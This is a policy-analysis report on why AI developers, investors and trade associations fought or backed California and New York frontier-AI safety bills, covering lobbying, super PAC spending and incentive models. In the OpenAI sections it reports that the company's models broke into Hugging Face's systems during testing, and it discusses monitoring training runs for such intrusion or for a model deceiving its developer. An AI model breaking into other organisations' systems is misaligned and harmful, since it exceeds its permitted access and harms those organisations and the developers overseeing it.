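Frontier developers disagreed about SB 1047. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic came to favor it after the August amendments, and Elon Musk endorsed it even though his company xAI would probably have had to comply. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, and that more than 130 start-up founders signed one from Y Combinator.

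Supporters outnumbered opponents on SB 53, a reversal from SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists 56 registered supporters, though one group, Encode, appears under three names, and only nine opponents, all of them business associations. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on either side. The two bills' counts aren't strictly comparable because the SB 1047 tally included individuals. There was also much less to object to in SB 53.

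| Type of actor | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (registered by September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Google, OpenAI and Meta against; Anthropic mildly for, after amendments; xAI's owner for | Anthropic for |
| Other large technology firms | Microsoft and IBM against | None in their own name |
| Venture investors | Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator against | One digital-assets fund for |
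| Start-ups | More than 130 founders against | A few for, such as Elicit |
| Trade associations | Against | Five against, four more against unless amended |
| Open-model groups | The AI Alliance against | None |
| Academics | Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for; Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun against | Several university groups for |

In New York, the trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed the RAISE Act, while labour groups, Hinton, and some start-ups and investors supported it. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz backs, was particularly active against the act. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising, some of it against other New York bills. Together, these sums exceed the highest estimate of what one developer would have spent on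 compliance in the first year ($283,000). Andreessen Horowitz itself would have had no duties under the act.

Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, sent early drafts to the leading AI companies, and some replied with detailed comments. He complained that venture capital groups in California had declined to negotiate over the text and then paid to defeat the bill.

### Why fight a rule that applies to someone else?

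A venture capital firm doesn't have to write a safety framework, but it owns shares in companies that might have to one day. Suppose a firm has invested in 100 AI start-ups, each with a 1% chance of growing large enough for the law to cover it. Each founder can reasonably ignore a rule that will probably never apply to their company, but the investor can't, because there is a 63% chance that the law will eventually cover at least one of the 100 (if their chances are independent). Venture funds also make most of their money from the few companies that grow that large. If a fund owns 10% of a company worth $50 billion, a rule that lowers the company's value by 1% costs the fund $50 million.

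Investors may also worry less than the public about the harm a rule is meant to prevent. A shareholder can lose only what the shares are worth, so a fund can do very well from a few successful companies even if another causes more damage than that company can pay for. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that venture capitalists tend to gamble on large profits and give less weight to potential risks, but Klein was campaigning for SB 1047. Investors would also lose a great deal if a catastrophe turned the public against the industry. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, gave a different reason for opposing the bill, warning that it would set a precedent for other states.

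Start-ups that build on other companies' models also worried that developers would publish less. Meta, whose open-weight Llama models had more than 300 million downloads by August 2024, argued that liability for other people's misuse would have this effect. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) made the same argument on behalf of small businesses, which it said use open models to compete with larger companies.

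Suppose a start-up saves $200,000 a year by using a free model, and a bill raises the chance that the publisher will stop releasing new ones by ten percentage points. The start-up's expected loss is $20,000 a year. That isn't enough to pay for a lobbyist, but it is more than enough reason to sign a letter against the bill.

An *Open Letter* asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 collected 228 signatures, mostly from founders, engineers and investors. Cole Roberts, who runs a healthcare start-up called Tulip Trials, wrote that the company couldn't do its work without open-source AI. The list is somewhat less broad than it looks, because at least four people signed twice and seven signatories worked for one company, Black Forest Labs, which makes image models and publishes the weights of some of them.

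These start-ups had little way of checking whether Meta would have stopped publishing its models, and Meta had an obvious interest in saying it might. Their fear may have been sincere but based on Meta's lobbying.

### How an association picks a side

A trade association has to take one position for members who often disagree. In *Stuck in Neutral* (2000), the political scientist Cathie Jo Martin argued that large American business associations compete for members, so their leaders try not to offend anyone. A small group of members who care intensely about an issue can then block a position that most members would accept. In 1993, for example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was willing to consider requiring employers to help pay for workers' health insurance. It reversed itself in early 1994, after some members and Republicans in Congress protested.

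Suppose an association has 20 members, and a bill would cost one of them $2 million and bring each of the others $200,000. Together, the members would gain $1.8 million if the bill passed. But the association opposes it, because the member that stands to lose $2 million will call the association's president every day, while the others won't argue with it over $200,000.

Members of a business association can leave if they disagree with it strongly enough. Apple and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric left the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over its opposition to climate rules. Most members stayed, though some of them probably disagreed too. A company that values an association's work on tax or trade has little reason to leave over one bill.

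The trade associations' letter about SB 53 may have been written with their larger members in mind. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet complained that the bill's heavier duties applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and pointed out that a smaller company such as China's DeepSeek could also build a dangerous model. A start-up would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to lower that threshold, but a large developer might, since Singla found that large firms are much more willing to support rules that also affect small ones. However, the objection wasn't merely self-serving, because Newsom's expert group had given a similar warning about thresholds based on a company's size.

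The associations also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They argued that special whistleblower rules for one industry would set a bad precedent. These complaints are more about legal risk and future rules than the cost of the paperwork.

### Opposing a bill without saying so

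A trade association lets a company oppose a bill without using its own name. This lowers k, the cost of opposition in the inequality at the start of this report, because members share the expense and customers rarely check who pays the association's dues. The Grocery Manufacturers Association's "Defense of Brands" account gave food companies this kind of anonymity.

It also makes a company's silence hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer privately opposes a bill. If no association existed, a developer that opposed the bill would say so 80% of the time, so silence would lower the chance that it was an opponent to

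(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

If an association will speak for the developer, it might object in its own name only 20% of the time. Silence then lowers the chance only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

So the absence of Google, Meta and Microsoft from the list of SB 53's opponents is weak evidence that they accepted the bill. Their membership of associations that opposed it is also weak evidence that they wanted it to fail, because the associations may have been following a few worried members. A letter that a company signs itself or a public disagreement with its own association is more informative. Anthropic's support for SB 53 put it at odds with most of the industry's lobby groups, so that support is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than silence is of what its competitors wanted.

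### Money in the 2026 elections

The fight over state laws moved into election campaigns in August 2025, when investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports a single federal framework that would override stricter state rules. Public First, a rival network, formed a few months later to support stronger regulation.

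| Network | Largest known donors | Spending | Some results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | $37.3 million on 50 races for Congress | Bores, whom it opposed, lost; its Senate candidate in South Carolina lost |
| Public First | Anthropic, $20 million to its nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei, $1 million | $26.8 million on races for Congress | Bores, whom it supported, lost |
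| California Leads | Mostly Meta and Google | $17 million on state legislative races | Almost all of its candidates won |

The figures for Leading the Future come from federal filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which put the network's fundraising at $80.8 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network had announced a total of more than $140 million by April, including its affiliates. Outsiders can't check the larger figure because one affiliate is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

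*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its gift on the condition that nobody use it for elections. But a group that receives $20 million for its policy work can spend more of its other money on campaigns, which weakens the condition. *The AI influence network's power players* (Axios, 2026) reported that the nonprofit had raised nearly $50 million by February and had disclosed no other donor.

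Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, and the two networks spent more on his race than on any other. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* counts $8.2 million from Leading the Future's side against him and $15.0 million from Public First's side for him. He came second in the Democratic primary in June. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's advertisements may have helped keep the RAISE Act's sponsor out of Congress, but they didn't replace him with an opponent of regulation. The governor had already signed the act, so the campaign made more sense as a warning to other legislators than as an attempt to stop it.

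By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, CNBC reported, but a super PAC can win most of its races by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The largest share of that money supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

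Meta concentrated its political spending on state elections. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* puts Meta's contributions to super PACs for non-federal elections at $65 million. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists Texas, Illinois and California among the states Meta targeted.

California Leads did better than the federal networks. In *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026), the labour leader Ada Briceño blames outside money for her primary defeat. Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen provided most of the $9.2 million that interest groups spent against Briceño and for a more moderate Democrat. But KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) notes that technology money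 mostly won in safe Democratic districts, where the choice was between two Democrats.

### How the spending compares with the cost of complying

At the highest estimate, the RAISE Act's paperwork would cost eight developers $13.6 million over ten years. Leading the Future spent more than half that amount opposing Bores, and $37.3 million, nearly three times the estimate, on all its races. Even if all 50 states copied the law, the eight developers would pay about $80 million under the earlier assumptions. For savings on paperwork alone to justify the $37.3 million, the spending would have to lower the chance of those laws by about 47 percentage points.

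Saving developers this paperwork therefore explains the spending very poorly. However, nobody can say how much of the money was about frontier safety laws, because Leading the Future also opposes state rules on consumer protection and liability, and it set up a separate committee in the autumn to support data centres. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology companies had also been lobbying on half a dozen data-centre bills in California.

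The donors' investments are a more plausible financial motive. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. If more favorable laws raised OpenAI's value by a hundredth of one percent, its owners would gain about $100 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could therefore have had a good financial reason to contribute to a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, even if he expected the company to spend nothing on compliance.

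Brockman's donations also show that a company may not have a single position. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits, while Brockman, its president, was one of the largest donors to a network that wanted to override state laws. Supporters of regulation also spend large sums. Anthropic gave $20 million, about 12 times the highest estimate of one developer's compliance costs over ten years, to a group that wants stricter rules.

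### Opposition on principle

Some people opposed these bills because they thought them bad policy. Several start-up founders who signed the veto letter asked Newsom to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the models themselves. One of them, Nick Schifano, preferred rules for specific kinds of deployment. Such rules could apply to Schifano's own company, FastCatalog.ai, whereas SB 1047 would not have. That makes simple self-interest a less convincing explanation, although the company builds on open models and so had a stake in keeping them available.

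Other signatories argued that the bill would make AI less safe. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, predicted that developers would copy one another's precautions because that would be the safest defence in court, while trying a better method would be a legal risk. Anthropic, which had far more experience of safety testing, similarly worried that the bill might lock the industry into poor practices.

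We can't infer what academics believed from their financial interests. Fei-Fei Li had founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Yann LeCun signed the veto letter as a New York University professor but was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Ion Stoica of Berkeley, the letter's first signatory, had co-founded the software company Databricks. But researchers tend to start or join companies because they are optimistic about a technology, and that optimism could also explain their opposition to SB 1047. Supporters faced similar suspicions. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, gave up about $20 million of shares in an AI company after critics called them a conflict of interest.

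Ron Conway, an investor and longtime ally of Newsom, lobbied against SB 1047 and later gave $500,000 to Leading the Future. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether his motive was financial, because his AI investments were no larger than those of many other people and he seemed to believe in technological progress for its own sake.

Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that preventing AI that could have saved people was "a form of murder". Someone who believes this would oppose a rule that might delay AI, even one that cost his companies nothing. He would also invest heavily in AI, so we can't conclude from his investments that he makes political donations only for financial reasons.

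## Why do AI developers sometimes back the rules they could fight?

A company's support for a rule can be as hard to interpret as its opposition. If a restaurant chain asks the city for stricter hygiene inspections, its owners may have learned that kitchens are more dangerous than they thought. But they may already have clean kitchens, or hope that the inspections will close some of their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for AI safety rules that would apply to them, and have published their reasons.

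### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, KQED reported. In its announcement on 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. It would have preferred a federal law but expected AI to advance before one passed. It also liked that SB 53 relied on disclosure, unlike SB 1047, which it said had suffered from "prescriptive technical mandates". Its support for SB 1047 had been much more hesitant. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in a 2024 letter that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but added that "we are not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

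Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was that developers might otherwise cut back their safety and disclosure work to keep up with one another as models became more powerful. A law that required all of them to disclose would remove that temptation. Senator Scott Wiener's office had also promoted the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments into a "level playing field".

The company also wanted the law to go further. It warned that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss some powerful models, asked that developers give more detail about their tests and precautions, and said regulators should be able to update the rules.

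### OpenAI's requests in 2026

OpenAI didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But on 21 August 2026, the company asked California to strengthen the law. According to the request quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026), OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for signs that they could break into another organisation's systems and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

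California's legislative session had only days left, and The Next Web said it was unclear whether lawmakers could make the changes in time. On 9 September, the governor's office was still telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

That same day, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed four more California bills, all of which became law within three weeks.

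| Bill | What it does | Who has most of the new duties | Became law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for approving independent organisations that assess AI | Auditors | 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and keeps unregistered ones from doing audits needed for compliance with state law | Auditors | 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires crisis support, age checks and parental controls on chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | 10 September |
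| AB 1864 | Makes companies that produce synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, follow federal screening standards | DNA synthesis companies | 30 September |

Lehane wrote that OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of these bills in the past and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen".

### Five explanations

A developer might support a safety law for at least five reasons, and each would lead it to ask for different things at different times.

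| Explanation | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| It has new beliefs about risk | Change its position after new evidence, seek rules aimed at the new danger, and accept costs itself |
| It wants to bind competitors to precautions it already takes | Support duties it already meets, and want its main competitors covered |
| It wants to burden its rivals | Seek expensive duties, and want smaller firms covered |
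| It wants to shape a law that will pass anyway | Declare its support late, and bargain over the text |
| It wants the public's trust | Declare its support loudly, often after bad news, and favour rules that cost it little |

A company can have several of these motives at once, and its executives may not agree on which one matters.

### Did OpenAI change its mind about the danger?

The timing fits OpenAI's own explanation well. In mid-July, Lehane was still warning states against "policy creep" and against taking on highly technical reviews. Five weeks later, after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI asked California to add a technical duty to its law. The request also addressed the right problem. Mission Local reported that a state official said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and KQED notes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI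 was running.

OpenAI had also begun to delay its own research. The Next Web reported that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's statement that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A delayed training run is better evidence of a change of mind than a LinkedIn post, because a company that didn't believe in the danger would have been reluctant to accept the delay.

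However, a jump in capabilities doesn't explain everything OpenAI endorsed. SB 1119 was a response to the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in 2025 after using ChatGPT. His death had little to do with the models of 2026. Attributing the need for new rules to the models' power also flatters OpenAI, because it leaves out the company's failure to contain them.

Employees' beliefs may matter as much as executives'. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 people who work in AI signed a letter asking the US government for a way to slow the AI race. Mission Local reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have given hundreds of thousands of dollars to support Wiener's campaign for Congress. A developer that fought every safety bill might find it hard to keep such employees.

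New beliefs explain Anthropic's endorsement less well. Anthropic had said for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it didn't cite any new evidence of danger when it endorsed SB 53. But the bill had changed since 2024 and now let developers choose their own precautions.

### Why a careful company might want a law

A company that thinks safety tests are worthwhile could run them without a law, but it might still want one. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to test their models thoroughly. The table shows the first developer's yearly profit in millions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of accidents. The second developer faces the same choices and profits.

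| | Competitor tests | Competitor skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 80 | 40 |
| **Developer skips tests** | 100 | 60 |

In an invented example, each of two AI developers earns $20 million a year more by skipping tests, whatever the other does. So both skip them and earn $60 million each, although each would earn $80 million if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a law that makes both developers test leaves each of them $20 million a year better off. A developer can therefore want the government to require something that it wouldn't do alone.

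If one developer tests anyway, perhaps because its founders insist, it earns only $40 million and would gain another $40 million from the law. Its competitor would lose $20 million and should oppose the law. This explanation therefore predicts that the most cautious developers will back safety laws first.

Anthropic gave similar reasons for supporting SB 53, and its later behaviour makes them more credible. Five months after the endorsement, it dropped its promise to pause development, partly because its competitors had made no such promise. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so it didn't prevent this and did less to level the playing field than Anthropic had suggested.

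One of Anthropic's three proposed improvements to SB 53, a duty to describe tests in more detail, also fits. Anthropic already publishes long documents about its models, so this duty would mostly affect developers that publish less. Its proposal to let regulators update the rules fits less well, because officials could use that power to impose duties that Anthropic doesn't already meet. In 2024 it objected to giving a new state agency a similar power. But Anthropic's support for SB 53 didn't depend on this change, so the company risked little by suggesting it.

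The desire to bind competitors can't fully explain why Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and others didn't. According to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had similar safety practices, so they should also have wanted to impose those practices on less careful competitors, but none of them endorsed the bill before it passed. The other three may have worried more about later state laws, or Anthropic may have been more afraid that it would have to loosen its own precautions.

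OpenAI's request in August 2026 fits the explanation better than its silence in 2025. By September it had expanded its monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and Lehane included this among its new safeguards. Once OpenAI was paying for this monitoring, it had a reason to want Google, Meta and xAI to pay for similar monitoring. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that voluntary restraint would spread, because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and asked whether anyone thought xAI would ever choose to.

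### Is the support a way to burden rivals?

Sceptics suspect developers want to raise their rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the software company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would need more safety staff and monitoring technology. AI Squared specialises in systems for controlling AI, so it might gain customers from such a law. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

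This suspicion is more plausible for OpenAI's request than for SB 53. Writing a safety framework costs too little to hurt any company the law covers, but monitoring requires engineers and a lot of computing power. If monitoring cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 10% for one with $500 million. A smaller developer would probably pay less, though, because it would have fewer training runs to monitor.

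The companies' positions on who should be covered count against the theory that they back regulation to burden small competitors. A company with that aim would try to lower SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, but Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies. OpenAI's Lehane wanted federal rules to apply only to a handful of rich laboratories and asked Congress not to use them to restrict open-weight models, many of which compete with OpenAI's products on price. Neither company risked much by taking these positions, because lawmakers were unlikely to regulate every start-up anyway, but a company trying to burden small developers would be unlikely to support exempting them.

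Even so, an exemption can shrink over time. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold for models will cover more developers as the technology improves, including some that may be unable to comply. The same could happen to the capability-based rules that OpenAI wants. Lehane expects open models to approach the abilities of today's frontier models. If Congress set the threshold at those abilities, the law might later cover the small developers he wants to spare. Congress would have to raise the threshold as the frontier advances to keep the law as narrow as he describes.

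Defenders of the companies reply that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers to entry. The fight over SB 1047 supports this. The bill had no revenue threshold and required expensive precautions, so it could have hurt a smaller competitor more than SB 53 could. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, provided an important exception in May 2023, when he told the Senate that a new federal agency should license the development of the most capable AI. Stigler pointed out that a licence can keep competitors out of a market, though Altman also said that start-ups shouldn't face the same burden. OpenAI didn't ask for a licence in its September 2026 proposals.

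### Supporting a law that will pass anyway

A company may also stop fighting a bill because it expects to lose. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $50 million as written, or $20 million with the developer's edits, which the sponsor will accept only if the developer supports the bill. Fighting the bill lowers its chance of passing by 20 percentage points, and supporting it raises that chance by five. Supporting the bill then has a lower expected cost than fighting it if the bill would have more than about a 37% chance of passing without the developer's involvement.

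If the bill starts with a 25% chance of passing, the developer's expected loss is 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million, if it fights the bill and 0.30 × $20 million, or $6 million, if it supports it, so it should fight. If the bill starts with a 90% chance, the expected loss is $35 million from fighting and $19 million from supporting, so it should support the bill. With these numbers, the developer should switch from fighting to supporting once the bill's starting chance exceeds about 37%, even if its views on AI and the bill haven't changed.

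OpenAI's endorsements in September fit this explanation because they came too late to influence the text of the bills. The legislature had already passed all four, and Newsom signed two of them on the day OpenAI announced its support, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported.

OpenAI had tried to influence SB 1119 much earlier. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes tense talks between OpenAI and the legislators behind the bill, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part. OpenAI had previously proposed its own ballot measure on children's safety. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and other advocates asked the company to withdraw it, saying it was too narrow and would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families were suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. The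 final SB 1119 nevertheless makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. OpenAI therefore backed a law that could increase its legal exposure, although it may have negotiated a milder version than it would otherwise have faced.

Anthropic also bargained over these bills. Forlini reports that it negotiated its way out of SB 1119 on the grounds that it doesn't allow users under 18. It endorsed SB 53 three days after lawmakers amended the bill. By then they had dropped the requirement for outside audits, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The bill also had good prospects. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0, and Ball, until recently a White House adviser on AI, told Transformer he was about 75% confident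 that Newsom would sign it (*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*).

But a 75% chance still meant that another veto was quite possible, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 only a year earlier. If he worried about hurting the industry, public support from a leading developer could have reassured him. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the outcome was uncertain, whereas OpenAI waited until it was law to take a position. The wish to shape an inevitable bill therefore explains OpenAI's early acceptance better than Anthropic's endorsement.

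It only partly explains OpenAI's August request. The state attorney general had opened an investigation, legislators had held a hearing on the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive had called on 3 August for mandatory disclosure of such incidents. OpenAI could reasonably expect stricter rules and may have wanted to suggest their wording. Its proposed wording on monitoring was fairly narrow, covering a model that could break into another organisation's systems but not one that only deceived its own developer.

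### Winning trust

Lehane argued openly that safety rules are good for business, because people won't adopt AI they don't trust. This could give OpenAI a reason to support a law even if it thought the law's precautions were unnecessary.

Backing the four state bills was an easy way for OpenAI to earn that trust. Three of them put most of their duties on auditors or DNA companies, so OpenAI could support them without taking on much work. AB 1864 might also help OpenAI by making it harder for a customer to turn an AI model's advice into a biological weapon. But OpenAI lost some goodwill in the software industry. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both audit bills and warned that they would create a separate Californian regime.

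The request to strengthen SB 53 was a more burdensome way to win trust, but it was also good publicity. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted by The Next Web, pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, complained that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

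OpenAI still wanted to limit what states could do. Lehane said he would rather Congress required independent technical assessments, but supported SB 813 because Congress hadn't acted. His list of federal requirements included testing, cybersecurity and incident reports, but not fines or liability. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wanted a national framework to override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that these positions are consistent if the company most wants to help write the rules.

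That may be true, but a company that wants to write the rules can still propose good ones. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, found its claim to have supported that law "a little funny". He still welcomed the August request, because many policymakers hadn't realised that a model could be dangerous before its release and might believe it if OpenAI told them.

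Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 could also have been good publicity. The company presents itself as safety-minded, and being the first to back the bill helped it look different from its competitors. But it hadn't recently had an embarrassing accident, so a sudden need to repair its reputation can't explain the timing.

### Why opposition isn't fixed

Some theories explain a firm's opposition by features that change slowly. They may explain why companies tend to oppose regulation, but they can't explain why OpenAI went from resisting SB 53 to asking for a stricter version in about a year. Wilson's grid predicts resistance whenever a rule burdens a few companies and benefits everyone, and Vogel thought American executives had inherited their distrust of the state from the nineteenth century. While OpenAI's position changed, frontier AI remained an industry of a few large American companies,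 and the public still stood to gain from preventing a catastrophe.

The size of the compliance cost can't explain the change either. Monitoring models throughout training would almost certainly cost more than everything SB 53 already required, so OpenAI was asking for a more expensive rule than the one it had resisted. In the inequality from the start of this report, the compliance cost (C) had gone up, so the indirect costs (I) must have fallen or the benefits (B) must have risen by enough to outweigh that increase. Both could have happened. A law adds less legal exposure when the attorney general is already investigating, and it benefits a company more when that company has just started paying for precautions its competitors might skip.

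Anthropic's reason was different. It thought SB 1047 took too much control away from developers, and became more supportive as lawmakers gave that control back. A developer can therefore become less opposed to a bill because the bill has changed or because the developer's own situation has.

Support can also disappear when a bill becomes less likely to pass. The developer in the earlier example backs a bill that has a 90% chance of passing, but should fight it again if the chance drops to 25%. If OpenAI supported federal rules mainly because it thought they were coming, a long deadlock in Congress would give it a reason to stop. By contrast, a developer that feared its own models would have even more reason to ask for the rules if they seemed unlikely to pass.

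## How can one tell which reason drives the opposition?

Firms usually say why they oppose a bill, but they choose arguments they expect to persuade legislators. A restaurant owner who fears that a refrigerator log will help a sick customer sue is unlikely to tell the city council so. The owner will say instead that the log will drive family restaurants out of business. An owner who hates paperwork or distrusts inspectors will say the same thing, so the council can't infer an owner's motive from the argument.

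Letters about AI bills have the same problem. When the venture capital association NVCA (2024) asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, it cited regulatory uncertainty, high compliance costs and liability in a single sentence. A member who worried about only one of these could still have agreed with that sentence.

What a firm leaves out is also hard to interpret. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about SB 1047 that said little about its whistleblower protections. The companies may not have minded these protections, or they may have known that attacking them would look bad. Anthropic, which was much friendlier to the bill, did complain that the protections were too broad and open to abuse.

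A request for a specific change is better evidence, especially if the firm offers its support in return, because outsiders can check what the firm does once lawmakers make the change. The table lists observations that would help distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | The firm softens when lawmakers cut tasks or pay for them | Firms that already do the work object as strongly as firms that don't |
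| Uncertainty | The firm asks for definitions and softens when it gets them | It fights a clear version just as hard |
| Lost discretion | It softens when it may choose its own precautions, even if the paperwork stays | It fights a rule that leaves every important decision to it |
| Precedent | It accepts the same duties if they come with a guarantee against stricter ones | It still objects when it has such a guarantee |
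| Legal exposure | It softens when lawmakers limit fines and lawsuits but keep the duties | It volunteers for more liability |
| Reputation | It asks for less alarming wording or less publicity | It pays for a loud campaign that draws attention to the danger |
| Mistaken belief | It drops an objection after reading the text or a correction | It repeats the objection although its lawyers know better |
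| Principle | It opposes similar rules that would benefit it | Its principles change when its interests do |

None of these observations is decisive. A firm that softens its opposition when lawmakers cut the fines may only have wanted an excuse to stop fighting a popular bill. But when lawmakers change some parts of a bill and keep others, firms' reactions can rule out some explanations, and SB 1047 changed substantially in August 2024.

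### What the amendments changed

Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. The table gives the main ones.

| Subject | Before | After | What it mostly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Possible for unsafe practices before any harm | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Legal exposure, discretion |
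| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability | Legal exposure |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", with factors for judging it | Uncertainty, legal exposure |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency with fewer tasks | Discretion |
| Court orders | The bill named shutdown and deletion as remedies | It no longer named them | Discretion |
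| Modifying someone else's model | A computing threshold that officials could change | No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million on computing | Uncertainty for start-ups |
| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before release | Discretion |
| Auditors | Voluntary state guidance | Binding state rules | Direct cost, which may rise |
| Safety documents | Sent to the state | Also published, with redactions | Legal exposure and reputation, which may suffer |

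The amendments therefore cut several indirect costs but left most of the compliance work in place. Developers would still have had to write a safety protocol, run tests and pay for a yearly audit. Developers that feared penalties or the new agency thus had a good reason to change their minds about the bill, but those that opposed it because of this work had little.

### Who changed position

Anthropic changed its position. In July it had offered to support the bill if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had asked for, and that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs.

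Direct cost doesn't explain the change well. Anthropic called the compliance burden "feasible" in August, but it had already described its own safety framework as a reasonable burden in July. Lawmakers had, however, largely addressed its main objections, which were to the Frontier Model Division and pre-harm enforcement. Most of its remaining worries were also about control. For example, the state could still write binding rules for auditors, and the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred.

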